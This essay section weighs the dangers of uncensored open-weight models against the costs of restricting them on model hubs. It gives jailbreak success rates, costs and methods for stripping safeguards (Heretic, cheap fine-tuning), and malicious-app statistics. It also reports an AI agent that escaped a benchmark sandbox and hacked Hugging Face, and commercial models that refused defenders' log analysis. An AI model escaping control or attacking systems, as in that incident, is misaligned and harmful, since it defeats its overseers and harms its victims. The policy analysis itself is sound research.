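Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in showing that open-weight models are dangerous. But other organisations have found similar abilities. The security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

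These results describe GLM-5.3 itself, and an uncensored copy may add little to the danger. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, and none of those techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. If each try had an independent 64 percent chance of success, an attacker would need about 1.6 tries on average to get an answer. Vonk reports that removing the safeguards completely costs about $1,200, and Stokel-Walker notes that the model then complied with every harmful request in one set of Anthropic's tests.

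An uncensored copy of GLM-5.3 therefore saves an attacker $1,200 and some failed attempts. If a hub removed all such copies but kept the original, attackers would lose little else. Removing uncensored copies would matter more for a model whose own safeguards worked well. GLM-5.2's safeguards do not seem to have worked well either. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the unmodified model helped with exploit development and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

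It is unclear whether GLM-5.3 has led to more crime. About a month after the model's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that little seemed to have changed, and that even an open-weight version of Mythos Preview would have accelerated existing risks rather than caused a disaster. A wave of serious software flaws and suspected hacks followed in October. Lambert (2026) largely kept to this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted to being nervous about it.

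Lambert's main reason is that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from people who visited it with Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit. Lambert does not link any of the October incidents to GLM-5.3, so they are weak evidence for either side. Victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used, so we can infer little about how much harm the model has done from a lack of public evidence after a month or two.

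### What programmers build with uncensored models

10a Labs looked for signs of misuse in the 1,643 applications it found on GitHub. It classified 411 of them (25 percent) as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers had designed them for hacking, fraud, making malware or producing content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. The other 1,232 were ambiguous. Of all the applications, 37 percent were general chatbots, 16 percent were cybersecurity tools and 16 percent processed documents. Nine were dedicated malware generators.

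The 25 percent figure is uncertain because an AI model did this sorting too, and nobody checked it by hand. The definition is also broad. A tool "designed for hacking" might belong to a criminal or to a company testing its own defences, and the code can look the same.

The figure is also a share of applications, which may differ greatly from the share of users or of harm. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) in total, or roughly seven each. One developer's malware generator had 25. Many of the applications may have hardly any users besides their developers, but one fraudster with a working tool can target thousands of people.

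Malicious applications often use the same models as harmless ones. That developer's malware generator runs on a version of Dolphin, a model family that many chatbots also use. 10a Labs explains that developers make such applications malicious through their instructions, interface and connections to other tools, not by further changing the model. Removing Dolphin from a hub would inconvenience developers of both malicious and harmless applications, and the hub's staff could not tell from the model's page which kind was more common.

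### How Hugging Face used an open-weight model against an attack

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent used a malicious dataset to run code on a company server, stole passwords and access keys, and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. It left a log of more than 17,000 events, and the security team wanted to use AI models to help reconstruct the attack.

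The team first tried commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but they would not help. The log contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own hardware and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model locally also let the team avoid sending the stolen passwords in the log outside the company.

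This is a good argument for keeping capable open-weight models available, but a weaker one for hosting uncensored models, because Hugging Face used Z.ai's original release with its safeguards. A defender would need an uncensored version only if the original refused too, which could happen more often if developers of open-weight models strengthen their safeguards.

Even then, an access gate might be enough. A known company's security team could pass a manual review that an anonymous account would fail. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model before an attack happens, and if they do, waiting a few days for approval would do them little harm. Hugging Face also says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

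Restricting downloads could not have prevented this attack, which no human directed. Hugging Face did not know at first which model was involved, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) identifies it as an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity benchmark.

Researchers also need open-weight models. A team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI managed to tamper with the safeguards of all 21 popular models it tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Sirisha Rambhatla, a professor who worked on the study, called the results "sobering" but still considers open-weight models essential to AI research and accountability. Researchers like these can make modified versions themselves, so they need the original models much more than they need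 uncensored copies from a hub.

### Can criminals remove the safeguards themselves?

Weidmann, who developed Heretic, and the security expert Alan Woodward disagree about uncensored models partly because they are concerned with different people. Most users may well ask for nothing harmful from these models, which Weidmann calls answering machines. Woodward worries about the minority who do, and told Stokel-Walker that freely available uncensored models are "a natural magnet for the bad guys".

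Suppose that 5 percent of the casual users in the two-group example would misuse the model. Of the 365 casual users who go without it, about 18 would have misused it and 347 would not. The hub therefore inconveniences about 19 harmless people for every misuse it prevents. That tradeoff may be reasonable if the misuse is a fake nude of a classmate and the harmless people only wanted to see what the model would say. It is much less reasonable if many of them are novelists or security professionals with no good alternative.

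Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves. In 2024 researchers stripped most of the safeguards from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200, according to Sokhansanj. Another team used 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every request it had refused. With Heretic, the work now takes one command. For a gang that expects to make $100,000 from an attack, even the $1,200 for GLM-5.3 is a minor expense.

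But hardly anyone seems to do this work. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had produced uncensored models, while the models in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million downloads. Even if each user had downloaded models 100 times, there would be 431,000 users, or about 400 for every producer. These counts come from different studies and leave out people who alter models privately. The other users may also have been capable of it, but they had no need to try while ready-made copies were available. If those copies disappeared, only some would bother to learn.

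The argument about determined criminals is therefore a good reason to doubt that hubs can stop a well-funded hacking group. But it applies much less to everyone else, so it does little to justify leaving celebrity deepfake models easy to find. It will apply to more people as tools like Heretic become easier to use.

A broader version of the argument, published in Lawfare, is that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on strengthening cybersecurity. Findings from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) give this some support. AISI found that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

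A delay of a few months can still be valuable. Defenders used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. But they had that time because Anthropic did not publish the model's weights. Once a company has published a model, removing the uncensored copies from a hub delays a skilled attacker only by the time it takes to make another. That may be hours or days, which is too short for defenders to fix many flaws.

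### Users who move to places with less oversight

A restriction could make things worse if the people who get the model elsewhere become more dangerous there. If a share d of the blocked users get the model elsewhere, the blocked group's total harm stays the same when those who get it each do 1/d times as much harm as before.

For the casual users in the example (d = 0.2), the ones who moved would have to become five times as harmful to cancel the restriction's benefit, which seems unlikely. For the determined users (d = 0.9), becoming 11 percent more harmful would be enough. But the restriction blocks only 8 of the 50 determined users, and about seven of those get the model elsewhere, so it could not increase the whole group's harm by much unless moving made those seven drastically more harmful.

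Oversight falls less when users leave a hub than when members leave a banned forum. Moderators and police can read what people post in a forum, but Hugging Face cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers. It does have download records, but users can already avoid identifying themselves by downloading ungated copies, as Sokhansanj points out. Police would therefore lose little information if those users switched to torrents. The users might be more likely to download malware, though, because Hugging Face removes it when someone finds it.

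Some alternatives have more oversight than a hub. The operator of a paid service may be able to read its customers' conversations and usually knows how they paid, so it could report a serious threat if it chose to look for one. But few mainstream services seem to offer uncensored models. Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for online access to models, in October 2025. Users could also turn to chatbots on Telegram, a messaging app that 110 of the applications in 10a Labs' study support.

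When a model is restricted, the people its users meet while looking for it elsewhere may matter more than the loss of oversight. Someone who used to download a celebrity model from Civitai without speaking to anyone might now have to ask for it in a forum or a Discord group, where experienced members teach newcomers to make their own. After r/The_Donald moved to its own site, its members' posts about their usual targets became more hostile. Nobody seems to have tracked the users of a restricted model in the same way, so we don't know how many join such groups or what they do afterwards.
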